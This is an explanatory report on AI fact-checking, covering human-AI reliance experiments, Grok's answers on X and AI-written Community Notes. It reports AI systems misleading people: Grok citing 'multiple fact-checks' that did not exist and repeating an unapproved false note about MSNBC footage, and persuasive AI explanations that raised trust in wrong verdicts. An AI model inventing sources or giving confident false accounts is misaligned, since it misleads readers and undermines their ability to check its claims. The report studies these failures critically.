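Software can test some steps before a person sees them. In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) measured the cost on 1,000 questions about financial reports, each requiring at least two calculations from text and tables. One system searched the report and answered in one call to GPT-5.4 mini. The other used the same model to plan its searches and write possible answers, which a checker then accepted or rejected.

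The checker, which had no access to the correct answers, tested whether the citations existed, whether the numbers came from the evidence, whether the arithmetic was correct, and whether the units, company and period matched. With enough budget, the system could use the checker's findings to repair a rejected answer. The software logged every planned and actual query, the evidence retrieved, each possible answer, the checks and repairs, and the reason the process stopped.

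The researchers set budgets in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. They counted each input token as about a sixth of an output token, in line with their prices.

| Budget in tokens | Maximum cost per question | Single answer | With planning and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.45 cents | 18.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | 0.68 cents | 20.6% | 24.0% |
| 42,000 | 18.9 cents | About 40% | About 44% |

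At 1,000 tokens, planning used up the budget before the system could write an answer. From 1,500 tokens upward, the more structured system was consistently 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate. The larger budget made a bigger difference because it let the simple system retrieve more evidence, which raised its accuracy from 18% to about 40%.

The checker may have contributed little to the improvement. At 1,500 tokens, the structured system could write only one answer and could not repair it. Rejecting that answer couldn't produce a correct one, so the gain at that budget probably came from better searches. The lead was only slightly larger at 42,000 tokens, when the system could try up to nine answers and make up to five repairs. Nolasque and colleagues did not test planning and checking separately, which would have shown how much each contributed.

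The log could still be worth the price to someone who has to check the work. Even at the largest budget, each question cost less than 19 cents, while finding the right table and redoing the calculation may take a person several minutes. However, the structured system failed on more than half the questions. Financial reports also keep all the evidence in one place, so checking a claim about a war could cost much more.

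Judging whether an explanation uses good evidence is harder for software. Talreja and colleagues tested three automated ways of scoring explanations against an expert's, and compared the scores with human grades. The best method used a language model that was given only the text. Its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the human grades, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but they were typically off by about 12 points out of 100. This error is nearly as large as the gap between the experts and the best models.

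Such a judge can show that one system is better than another when its scores are averaged over hundreds of explanations, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to trust a single explanation. A judge that was also given the photograph did worse, with a correlation of 0.50, but the photograph may not be the cause, because that judge also used a different model and a simpler comparison. All three methods also needed an expert's explanation to compare against, which nobody has for a new photograph.

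### Letting models argue

Debate is another way to look for errors. *Fact or Fake?* (2026) describes a system in which a model first gathers evidence about a claim's text and image. Other AI agents then argue for competing answers, and a neutral judge reaches a verdict.

A debate could have helped with the Valencia photograph. If one agent had argued for Venice, its opponent could have pointed out that the number plate was Spanish and that a shirt doesn't identify a location. The record would then have included the best objection to the answer, and a reader could have checked it against the picture. Debate is most promising when the evidence already contains a fact missing from the original answer.

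A debate can't supply evidence that neither side has. Two agents could argue at length about architecture and muddy water without finding the page that credits Saiz. The judge might also prefer the more persuasive argument, even if the other side has better evidence. Requiring each objection to cite a specific step and a saved source would make it easier to see whether the judge chose well. Each round needs more model calls, so it makes sense to search for the original photograph before debating its clues.

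### When the checker makes the same mistake

A second model often makes the same mistakes as the first. CJR reports that most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's test mistook Pope Leo XIV for one of his predecessors, usually Pope Francis, which led to wrong dates and photographers. If one of those chatbots had checked another's fact-check, it would probably have confirmed the mistake.

Shared errors don't always produce the same final answer. In an example from Anthropic, Mythos 5 correctly placed a photograph of a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both focused on a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand, but Sonnet chose Wellington and Opus eventually chose Melbourne, in Australia. Their disagreement would have alerted a reader to a problem, but a vote between the two cities would not have fixed it because both were wrong.

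Extra checkers help much less when their errors overlap. Suppose a fact-checking system writes 100 wrong steps and each checker catches 80% of the errors it is capable of spotting:

| Checkers | Errors left if mistakes are independent | Errors left if all checkers share 50 of them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| One | 20 | 60 |
| Two | 4 | 52 |
| Three | 0.8 | 50.4 |

Adding more similar checkers cannot bring the total in the last column below 50, and each new approval makes the remaining errors look more credible. Nolasque and colleagues warn that systems built on the same model will make related mistakes. They also cite a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues, which found that models are poor at correcting themselves without outside feedback.

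A checker is more useful if it uses different evidence from the original answer. A reverse image search doesn't interpret the words on a shirt, so it can catch Grok's error even if every language model makes the same inference from them. A calculator can likewise catch an arithmetic mistake. When another model does the checking, the software can hide the original answer and ask "Where was this taken?" instead of "Is this Venice?". This avoids suggesting an answer, but it doesn't remove mistakes the models learned in training.

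Different tools can also share a source, just as the three photo agencies all passed on SalamPix's pictures. If a record traces each copy back to its supplier, the reader can see that the copies are one piece of evidence.

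## Do people judge AI fact-checks better when they can see the evidence?

A record that takes a minute to check is useful only if readers check it and judge the claim better as a result. Researchers test this by showing people claims with an AI system's answer, which is sometimes wrong, and varying what else is on the screen. They then count people's correct judgements separately for right and wrong AI answers. The overall result depends on how often the AI is right:

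people's accuracy = (AI's accuracy × people's accuracy when the AI is right) + ((1 − AI's accuracy) × people's accuracy when the AI is wrong)

Suppose an explanation makes people agree with the AI more often, so that their accuracy rises from 70% to 85% when the AI is right and falls from 50% to 30% when it is wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the explanation raises their overall accuracy from 66% to 74%. If the AI is right only 40% of the time, the same explanation lowers it from 58% to 52%. Even in the first case, people would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI every time, which would have made them right 80% of the time.

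### The case for explanations that people can verify

Fok and Weld, whose maze example showed how a drawn path lets people verify an answer, set a demanding test for explanations. A person and an AI together should do better than either would alone. They listed 29 experiments that had measured this. The pair did better in all five experiments where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the other 24, the pair clearly failed 21 times and succeeded three times, but in those three, showing people only the AI's answer and confidence score also worked.

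The pattern is striking but partly circular, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. In their examples, a reader can verify where Albert Einstein was born from a sentence in a trusted source that names Ulm, but can't verify that a film review is positive from a few highlighted phrases of praise, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

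A difficult fact-check is more like a variation on the maze that has three exits, where the question is which exit has the shortest route. If the AI draws a route to one exit, a person can confirm that it works but not that the others are longer. Fok and Weld predict that showing this one route would not help, but that showing the shortest route to each exit would. A fact-check that quotes only the passages supporting its verdict has the same problem as the single route, because readers can confirm the quotations but can't see what the AI left out.

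### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Two early experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. They measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed.

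ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but three of the 20 true ones. It labeled four true headlines false and gave an uncertain verdict on the other 13. Its fact-checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks written by people improved this discernment by 18 percentage points. Belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled false fell by about 13 points, and belief in the false headlines with uncertain verdicts rose by 9.

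The experiment shows that a poor checker can mislead people, but we can learn little from it about the value of evidence. The human fact-checks worked mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely confirmed. They might have done so even if they had been one-word verdicts.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of explanations and evidence separately. They divided 80 online workers into five groups and asked each person to judge 20 claims that other people had written to be deceptive. ChatGPT based its explanations on the same ten Wikipedia passages that some of the groups could read.

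| What people saw | Their accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Their accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people who read ChatGPT's explanation judged 74% of claims correctly, and people who read the passages judged 73% correctly. Both groups were less accurate than ChatGPT, which got 78% right. People with the explanation were faster, averaging about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than guessing.

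The results for the passages support Fok and Weld's argument, but the results for people who saw both the passages and the explanation complicate it. Although this group had the evidence they needed to check the answer and spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, they got 43% right when ChatGPT was wrong, compared with 54% for people who saw the passages alone. Each group had only 16 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but it suggests that a confident verdict can influence people even while they are reading the evidence against it.

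People who saw only the explanation could sometimes catch a mistake in it. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT labeled this false, even though its explanation gave Osterville, Massachusetts, as his place of death and the Bronx as the site of his grave. Contradictions like this accounted for about 41% of the cases in which people rejected a wrong explanation.

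### Sources that most people never open

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) directly compared bare answers with answers that came with an explanation, three links to sources, or both. They asked 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions and showed them a fictional chatbot's answer to each. The researchers did not tell participants that the chatbot, called Theta, was wrong half the time.

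| What came with Theta's answer | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 |

Sources helped people whether Theta was right or wrong. Explanations helped more when it was right but made things worse when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate chatbot, adding an explanation to the sources would help on balance once the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time.

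Even with sources, people accepted most of the wrong answers. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of an earlier group got right, so many participants probably found the wrong answer more plausible. Accepting it may have been reasonable. Fok and Weld point out that someone who is right 60% of the time should normally defer to an AI that is almost always right, even though it will occasionally mislead them. Users had no way of knowing that Theta was much less reliable than that.

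The sources improved people's judgement, but they also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. This is worrying because 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and people opened a source only about 26% of the time when they could. Kim and colleagues had checked that the links were real and relevant, but invented citations could give an AI system the same credibility with readers who don't open them.

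Opening the sources seemed to help. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who opened none. But people chose whether to open the sources, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. They still gave the wrong answer more often than not, although the sources were mostly accurate.

A contradiction in the explanation helped people about as much as an open source did. For example, Theta put more than two-thirds of South America's population in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When the AI's answer was wrong, people got 30.3% right if the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% if it was consistent. Rough division is enough to catch the error about Brazil, which suggests that people are more likely to check a step when they can do it on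 the spot.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

If a verdict makes people read the evidence less critically, leaving the verdict out might help. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on sentences from Gemini's answers. Their AI checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence. Its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave the most common verdict.

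The checker judged 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences correctly, while people working alone averaged 75.1%. But its accuracy was only 60.5% on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. The researchers therefore focused on these sentences and showed different groups different parts of the checker's work.

Search results and quotations without a verdict worked best. They were the only form of help that improved people's judgement when the checker was right without harming it when the checker was wrong. When the checker was right, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% without help to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

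People who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict together reached 86% accuracy when the checker was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. The verdict alone also helped when it was right, and when it was wrong, the drop in accuracy was small enough to be chance. Adding reasons to a wrong verdict seems to have made it more misleading, even though people could check the quotations that came with them.

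The quotations may have been sound even when the checker drew the wrong conclusion from them, which would help explain why people did well with the quotations alone. Jain and colleagues also tried showing people two complete cases, one for each verdict. This prevented over-reliance, but people did no better than they did without help. Similarly, people in Si and colleagues' experiment did no better with ChatGPT's opposing arguments than with plain passages.

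The researchers combined people and AI by accepting the checker's confident verdicts and giving the remaining sentences to people, along with the quotations. When a majority vote decided each of those sentences, the combination was right 91.3% of the time. This beat both the checker alone and people alone, so it met Fok and Weld's test. Part of the gain came from asking people only about the sentences where their help was likely to be needed.

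### When everyone can open the evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence on the same screen as the verdict. They recruited 208 people online and gave each person eight claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. An AI system labelled each claim true or false and stated how certain it was. Half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict.

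One group also read the reasons for the verdict, and another read the reasons for the system's level of certainty. The third group saw only the verdict and the certainty written out as a sentence. One claim, which the system rated false, was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The system's explanation cited a document showing that the claim misrepresented a quotation. In the original quotation, a badly placed windmill might never repay the energy, but one on a good site could do so within three years. Participants could open the document to check this.

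For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. In an earlier small trial, participants had judged the claims directly, but they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore asked about the verdict instead and limited participants to five minutes per claim.

| Group | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
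|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Everyone | 73.4% | 35.7% | 64% |

People were about twice as likely to use a correct verdict as a wrong one. The type of explanation made no significant difference to this, although a study of this size could miss a small effect. People without an explanation were much more likely to open all the evidence. The explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading without making people noticeably worse at spotting wrong verdicts.

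The experiment can't show what evidence adds to a bare verdict, because every group could open the documents. Some participants may have rejected wrong verdicts because of what they already knew, but participants said they used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions and their own knowledge in 20.3%. Choosing "do more research" is also easier than working out the right answer. Someone who chose it every time would never accept a wrong verdict but would learn nothing from the correct ones.

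Participants who read an explanation rated it as more helpful than the restated verdict, although it didn't measurably improve their decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, distinguishes explanations that seem understandable from those that help people achieve their goal. A developer who relied on user ratings could easily mistake the first kind for the second.

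Far more people opened the evidence than in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Warren and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the documents were on the same screen rather than on outside websites. The explanations' references to particular passages can't be the main reason, since the group without explanations opened the most evidence. The task may have mattered too, because people who have to decide whether to use a verdict have more reason to check it than people answering trivia questions.

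People who trusted the AI more tended to follow its verdicts and use its explanations, but made less use of the evidence. Trust was only weakly linked to the use of explanations and evidence, but the results suggest that the people most likely to accept a wrong verdict are somewhat less likely to look at the documents that could correct it.

Other experiments also found that looking at evidence doesn't prevent over-reliance. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some who remained uncertain agreed with the chatbot instead of investigating further. A warmer conversational style made this more likely. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), both retrieved passages and AI explanations helped people check an AI's answers faster without making them less accurate. However, the explanations also increased people's trust in that AI and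 made them rely on it more when an answer synthesised information.

Seeing how the AI did its work may help people decide when to overrule it. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) studied people checking articles based on data. Participants who inspected the AI's code and other parts of its process were more selective about overriding it. This was an observed association, so those who looked at the code may already have been more discerning. Participants also judged the AI's outputs separately, often accepting its written conclusions while rejecting its faulty charts.

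### Ten days later

Seeing the evidence could also help people learn how to check the next claim. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 961 people and a fact-checking system of the same name. One group received a summary with a verdict and sources. Another explored the evidence with Althea's guidance, choosing whether to look at the source, earlier fact-checks, evidence on smaller questions, or arguments from both sides. A third group searched for evidence on their own, and a fourth read unrelated news. About ten days later, everyone who returned took a test without Althea's help.

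| Group | Accuracy after the task | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary with a verdict | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Guided evidence | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Own search | 73.2% | Not tested | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

At first, both groups that used Althea were about 10 points more accurate than people who searched on their own. Professional fact-checkers had already settled nearly all of the claims, and Althea could look up their conclusions. The immediate results therefore mostly show how much AI helps when it is right.

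Ten days later, most of this advantage had disappeared. On new claims, people who had used Althea did no better than people who had read unrelated news. Working through the evidence helped no more than reading the summary, even though the guided group used more kinds of checks. People who had searched on their own got 77.1% of the new claims right.

Churina and colleagues suggest that people learn more from an answer they work out themselves than from one they receive. This is plausible, but the experiment supports it only moderately. The researchers added the search group in a second phase, so they did not assign people to it at random alongside the other groups. Only 45.8% of the search group returned for the second test, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups, and those who found the task difficult may have been more likely to drop out. The search group still came out ahead after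 a worst-case correction for dropout. It had also worked without AI both times, while the other two groups had to work without a tool they had used before.

The experiment doesn't cleanly test whether leaving out the verdict helps people learn. The paper first says the guided version gives no verdict, but its discussion says both Althea groups received one from the system. The summary also showed its sources, so neither group saw a bare verdict.

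An earlier study by Rani and colleagues, which Churina and colleagues describe, found a similar decline. A persuasive AI dialogue immediately made people better at judging news, but their unassisted accuracy had fallen significantly four weeks later. Only 67 people completed the study.

Searching without help takes more effort and is less enjoyable. The search group's second session received an average rating of 3.5 out of 5, by far the lowest in the experiment. For someone checking a single post, Althea's summary is more accurate and probably more pleasant to use. Practice at searching looks more promising for a teacher who wants students to manage without AI. The second test contained claims without AI verdicts, so it didn't measure whether this practice would also help people notice when an AI is wrong.

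### What professional fact-checkers need

These experiments recruited members of the public, so their results may not apply to professionals. Readers mainly have to decide whether to believe a claim, but fact-checkers have to publish and defend a conclusion, so even a correct verdict is of limited use to them without evidence that others can examine. The fact-checkers interviewed in 2025 for *Show Me the Work* stressed steps that their audiences could repeat. Warren and colleagues also cite research with practitioners, which found that practitioners need to understand how an AI system reached its prediction.

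Members of the public may accept confidence scores more readily than the fact-checker who questioned such scores in the 2025 interviews. Participants in the 2026 experiment used 62.6% of the verdicts that the system gave with high certainty and 46.5% of the others. The researchers had chosen the claims so that both kinds of verdict were right equally often, so following the certainty score gave participants no advantage.

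Professionals also need to know who published the evidence. Warren and colleagues removed the sources' names so that participants' opinions of the sources wouldn't affect the results, and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some still found the documents hard to trust without names and looked for other signs of quality, such as statistics. A fact-checker who relied on numbers from an unnamed source could easily repeat someone else's mistake.

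Expertise can make the same evidence easier to verify. Fok and Weld note that people need enough knowledge of a task to recognise a correct solution. For example, a picture editor who knows that an agency has supplied manipulated photographs can spot a problem in a credit line that most readers would miss. That editor may find a full record more useful than the public would, including details that would only slow other readers down.

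The closest evidence on skilled users comes from a later round of Jain and colleagues' experiment, after participants had practised. People working without help got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1%. On the sentences where the checker was least confident, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the complete output with its verdict and confidence score made people less accurate. This suggests that help designed for beginners may not help newsroom staff, although practice on one task is not the same as professional training.

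One participant in Churina and colleagues' experiment, who worked in the media, wanted AI to find primary sources without offering opinions. "I want it to fetch the documents so I can read them," he wrote.

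## How can someone contest an AI system's factual claim?

A reader who checks the documents behind an AI answer may find that the answer is wrong. To get it corrected, the reader needs stated reasons to dispute, a place to submit the objection, and someone who is obliged to respond. The correction must then reach the people who saw the error.

The X users who disputed Grok's answer about Hana's photograph could object by replying in the same thread. But Grok credited Reuters only vaguely, so they had little to challenge, and nobody at xAI had to respond. The correct answer they got on 28 July did not help people who had already shared the wrong one.

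People have more ways to contest other kinds of factual claim. The table compares a chatbot's reply with a Community Note, a professional fact-check under the code of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), and evidence in court.

| | Ground to attack | Place to object | Who has to answer | Who sees a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's reply on X | Sometimes a named source, more often "reports" | The same thread | Nobody | Mainly the person who asked |
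| Community Note | A short text, usually with a link | Ratings, or a rival note | Nobody, but poor ratings can remove the note | People who view the post afterwards |
| Fact-check under the IFCN code | Sources in enough detail to repeat the work | The publisher's complaints procedure | The publisher, if the evidence is credible | As many of the original readers as the publisher can reach |
| Evidence in court | Exhibits, testimony and expert methods | The hearing, and often an appeal | The judges | The parties, and the public if the court publishes its reasons |

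Courts come closest to meeting all four needs. The MH17 judges, for example, explained why they gave Almaz-Antey's calculations no weight. But normally only the parties to a case can object, and most disputed posts never reach a court.

### An answer in 59 seconds

A chatbot's reply is easy to question but often hard to refute. Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of posts from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained "is this true", "is this correct", "factcheck this" or "fact-check this", which gave them 47,899 queries. They dropped queries about deleted posts and about replies within conversations, leaving 36,675, and found Grok's answers to 30,390 of these. Another AI model, Claude, sorted the answers by the evidence each gave.

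Only about 30% of these answers named or linked a source, and most of the rest referred to unnamed reports or searches. An answer counted towards the 30% even if it only named an organisation such as Reuters, so the share with a source that a doubter can open must be smaller. The sample left out people who asked only "is this real?", a natural question about a photograph, so the shares may be different for pictures.

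Grok took a median of 59 seconds to answer. On posts where X also displayed a Community Note, the note appeared a median of 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok. Only 55 of the 968 posts with a displayed note had one before that first question, so the first person to ask almost always had no note to compare with Grok's answer.

Users can contest a claim by replying to Grok, but a correction may appear only in their own thread. In September 2025 Grok misidentified the Metropolitan Police's video of a London rally as footage from 2020. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the 'Unite the Kingdom' rally* quotes a later reply in which Grok told one user that "a prior Grok response" had been mistaken. Anyone else who had seen the earlier answer would have had to come across that reply to learn of the correction.

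### Why a true post gets no note

Community Notes offers a more public way to respond. A contributor writes a note and labels the post either "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", and other contributors rate the note. X displays a note only if it has the status "Helpful", which X's software gives only to notes whose writers chose the label "potentially misleading".

The rule dates from March 2022, when X stopped giving any status to notes that confirmed a post, because raters often said the post didn't need a note. Later that year X began to give these notes other statuses again, but not "Helpful", though it says it plans to. Wack and Warren found that contributors had still written 2,981 confirming notes on the posts in their sample. Raters marked these notes helpful more often than notes that flagged a post (60.6% against 50.0%), but X displayed none of the confirming notes.

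If Grok calls an accurate post false, the person who posted it can't get a note beneath the post confirming that it is true. Contributors can only flag other posts that repeat Grok's mistake.

### How raters decide

X doesn't count a simple majority, because a large political camp could then approve its own notes. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the model at the core of the system. It treats a rating of helpful as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0:

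predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates all these numbers from past ratings. If one side likes a note and the other dislikes it, the last term accounts for the difference and the note's helpfulness score stays low. A note needs a score of at least 0.40, so people who normally disagree usually have to rate it helpful.

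The score also depends on how many people have rated the note:

helpfulness = average support × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 9)

A note's average support is its average rating after the software adjusts for the overall average, the raters' generosity and their viewpoints. A note with an average support of 0.6 scores 0.21 after five ratings and reaches 0.40 after 18. This makes it harder for a few friends to get a note published, but a correct objection can also remain unpublished because too few people have rated it. X has since added a second model that can approve some notes with fewer ratings. Even so, Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post.

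Contributors use the same system to object to a note that is wrong. They can rate it unhelpful or propose a better one, but the original author doesn't have to reply. X locks the note's status two weeks after its creation, so later evidence can't change that status.

### Notes that AI programs write

AI programs have written Community Notes on X since September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the process from inside X's Community Notes team. A developer's program receives a feed of posts that users have doubted, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether the post is true. X tests the program's 50 latest notes before letting people rate its work. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a check for abuse. Another model predicts whether raters would find the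 notes helpful. These tests don't check whether the linked pages support the notes.

Once a program has passed, its daily limit depends on how people rate its notes:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) ÷ all notes counted

A program with 25 helpful notes and 5 unhelpful ones out of 100 has a hit rate of 20% and can submit up to 500 notes a day. At 10%, the limit is 50. X tells raters that the notes are AI-written. The raters decide whether X displays them, as they do for notes by people.

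In June 2026 a single program, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes that X displayed. Miller's team built it with Grok models. It goes further than X's entry test by comparing screenshots of a post with screenshots of the linked pages. If a note says a picture is old, the program looks for exactly the same picture in the source.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

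X displayed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones. However, the program had access to a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first, which gave them more time to collect ratings. Raters tended to prefer the AI notes. Those near the political centre scored them about 0.10 higher than the human notes on a scale from 0 to 1, and this advantage shrank towards both extremes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, 71.0% of the comparisons were ties, 15.8% favoured the AI note and 13.2% favoured the human one.

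R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found the opposite pattern in display rates. Between September 2025 and March 2026, X displayed 18.0% of all AI notes and 8.9% of all human ones. Both results can be true because people also write many notes on posts that AI programs rarely cover, such as cryptocurrency scams. R Street also found that AI programs labeled every post they wrote notes on as misleading. It says they have no other option, but X's developer guide also lists a label for posts that are not misleading. Either way, AI writers have not filled the gap in notes confirming that posts are accurate.

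A helpful rating doesn't prove that a note is accurate. In Li and Bakker's study, raters who found fault with a note called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6%). They called AI notes unnecessary more often than human ones (36.6% and 25.7%), often because the program had treated a joke or an opinion as a literal claim. The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker suggest adding reverse image search and SynthID to their program.

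Grok's role in writing notes also makes Grok and Community Notes less independent than they look. Grok has cited notes as evidence in its replies, as DFRLab found with the fake airport video, and a Grok model may now have written the note. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of the human notes linked to Grok. When Grok and a note agree, readers need to know whether one is based on the other.

X has also tried letting objections change a note's text. In Collaborative Notes, which began in February 2026, Grok drafts a note, and contributors rate it and suggest changes. The system notifies them whether it has accepted or rejected their suggestions. This is the closest X comes to a duty to answer objections, although the software that wrote the draft also decides whether to accept them. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions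 of these notes. Suggestions that corrected facts or added context were the most likely to change the text, and those that challenged a draft's main claim improved its rating most. X displayed these notes less often than ordinary human or AI notes, and a shortage of raters was a main reason.

### The MSNBC footage

On 18 October 2025, MSNBC showed aerial footage of a huge crowd on Boston Common at a "No Kings" protest against President Trump. An AI note writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note attributing the video to a 2017 protest. Raters never approved the note, but CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that screenshots of it spread. Grok's replies to users repeatedly dated the footage to 2017, apparently because of the note. Senator Ted Cruz then accused Democrats of "dishonestly sending around" an old video.

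Grok's answers referred to the note, which gave doubters something to examine. The screenshot showed the label "Not shown on X. Needs ratings", so anyone who read it closely could see that the note was only a proposal. BBC Verify found that none of the note's three links supported the claim about the footage.

One link apparently led to Wikipedia's article on the Boston Free Speech Rally of August 2017. Thompson (2025), in *MSNBC Did NOT Broadcast Old Footage From 2017*, found aerial footage of that day's counter-protest and compared it with the No Kings crowd. In 2017 the cameras focused on the area around the Parkman Bandstand, while the 2025 crowd stood in a different part of the Common. She marked both places on a satellite image so readers could check. If the note had said only "2017", she would have had to consider every large protest in Boston that year.

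That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"* (2025) reports that Grok had also cited "multiple fact-checks", which did not exist. A doubter could test the note by opening three links, but could test the unnamed fact-checks only by searching for them and finding nothing.

Several checks worked without the note. BBC Verify searched for frames from the video, found no copies from before the protest, and saw the same signs, tent and stage in local stations' footage. Jacobson and Tuquero (2025), in *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017*, used a television monitoring service to confirm that MSNBC had aired the footage at about 11:35 that morning, and found similar views from four Boston stations. This evidence would have refuted a bare verdict too. The note also showed where the mistake had probably come from, and that its author had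 no evidence for the date.

Grok eventually corrected its answer and began citing BBC Verify after one of the team's journalists posted on X. Zesty Walnut Grackle acknowledged its error with a screenshot of its own note. Cruz's post disappeared from his account, but That's Nonsense had seen no correction from him when it published its article. X's approval rule had kept the false note off the video, but it didn't stop people from sharing screenshots or Grok from repeating the claim. Contributors also couldn't have added a note to MSNBC's clip saying it was genuine.

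### Publishing a correction and asking again

Grok's use of BBC Verify suggests that people can correct a chatbot by publishing evidence it will find. Full Fact's 2026 trial gives some idea of how well this works. Before publishing a fact-check, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about the claim, then asked again after publication. In the first five months, they listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after, with some entries covering several models. The list doesn't give the number of questions asked, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

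Full Fact's published corrections fixed some AI answers but not others. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model had all said that a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight was real, and all three got it right after Full Fact's article appeared. Grok and one Gemini model also used Full Fact's work to correct their answers about AI-generated images of Earth from the Artemis II mission, but two other Gemini models kept giving wrong answers. Grok also continued to call an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest real.

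Grok falsely claimed that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact published its article, Grok corrected the claim but introduced a new error, saying that Mamdani was not the mayor.

When a model cited Full Fact, the article probably caused the change. The other improvements are harder to explain because the trial had no comparison group of claims that Full Fact didn't publish articles about.

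OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a programming interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. The use of links matters because a model that can't open the image or video has to guess its content from the surrounding text. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that most people don't use the developer channel that Full Fact used. It added that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the website could probably find the published fact-checks, so the result is weak evidence of what users would have seen before publication. X did not comment.

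Full Fact could influence chatbots' answers because it publishes articles that chatbots search for and cite. Most people who spot a mistake can't do this, so sending their evidence to a fact-checker may work better than arguing with the chatbot.

### What fact-checkers owe a complainant

Fact-checkers who sign the IFCN's code accept duties that no chatbot company took on in Full Fact's trial. *The commitments of the Code of Principles* requires them to give their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the work, unless this would endanger someone. They must also have a visible corrections or complaints policy, which has to state whether some complaints may go unanswered. If someone provides credible evidence of a mistake, they must correct it openly and try to make sure that users of the original see the correction.

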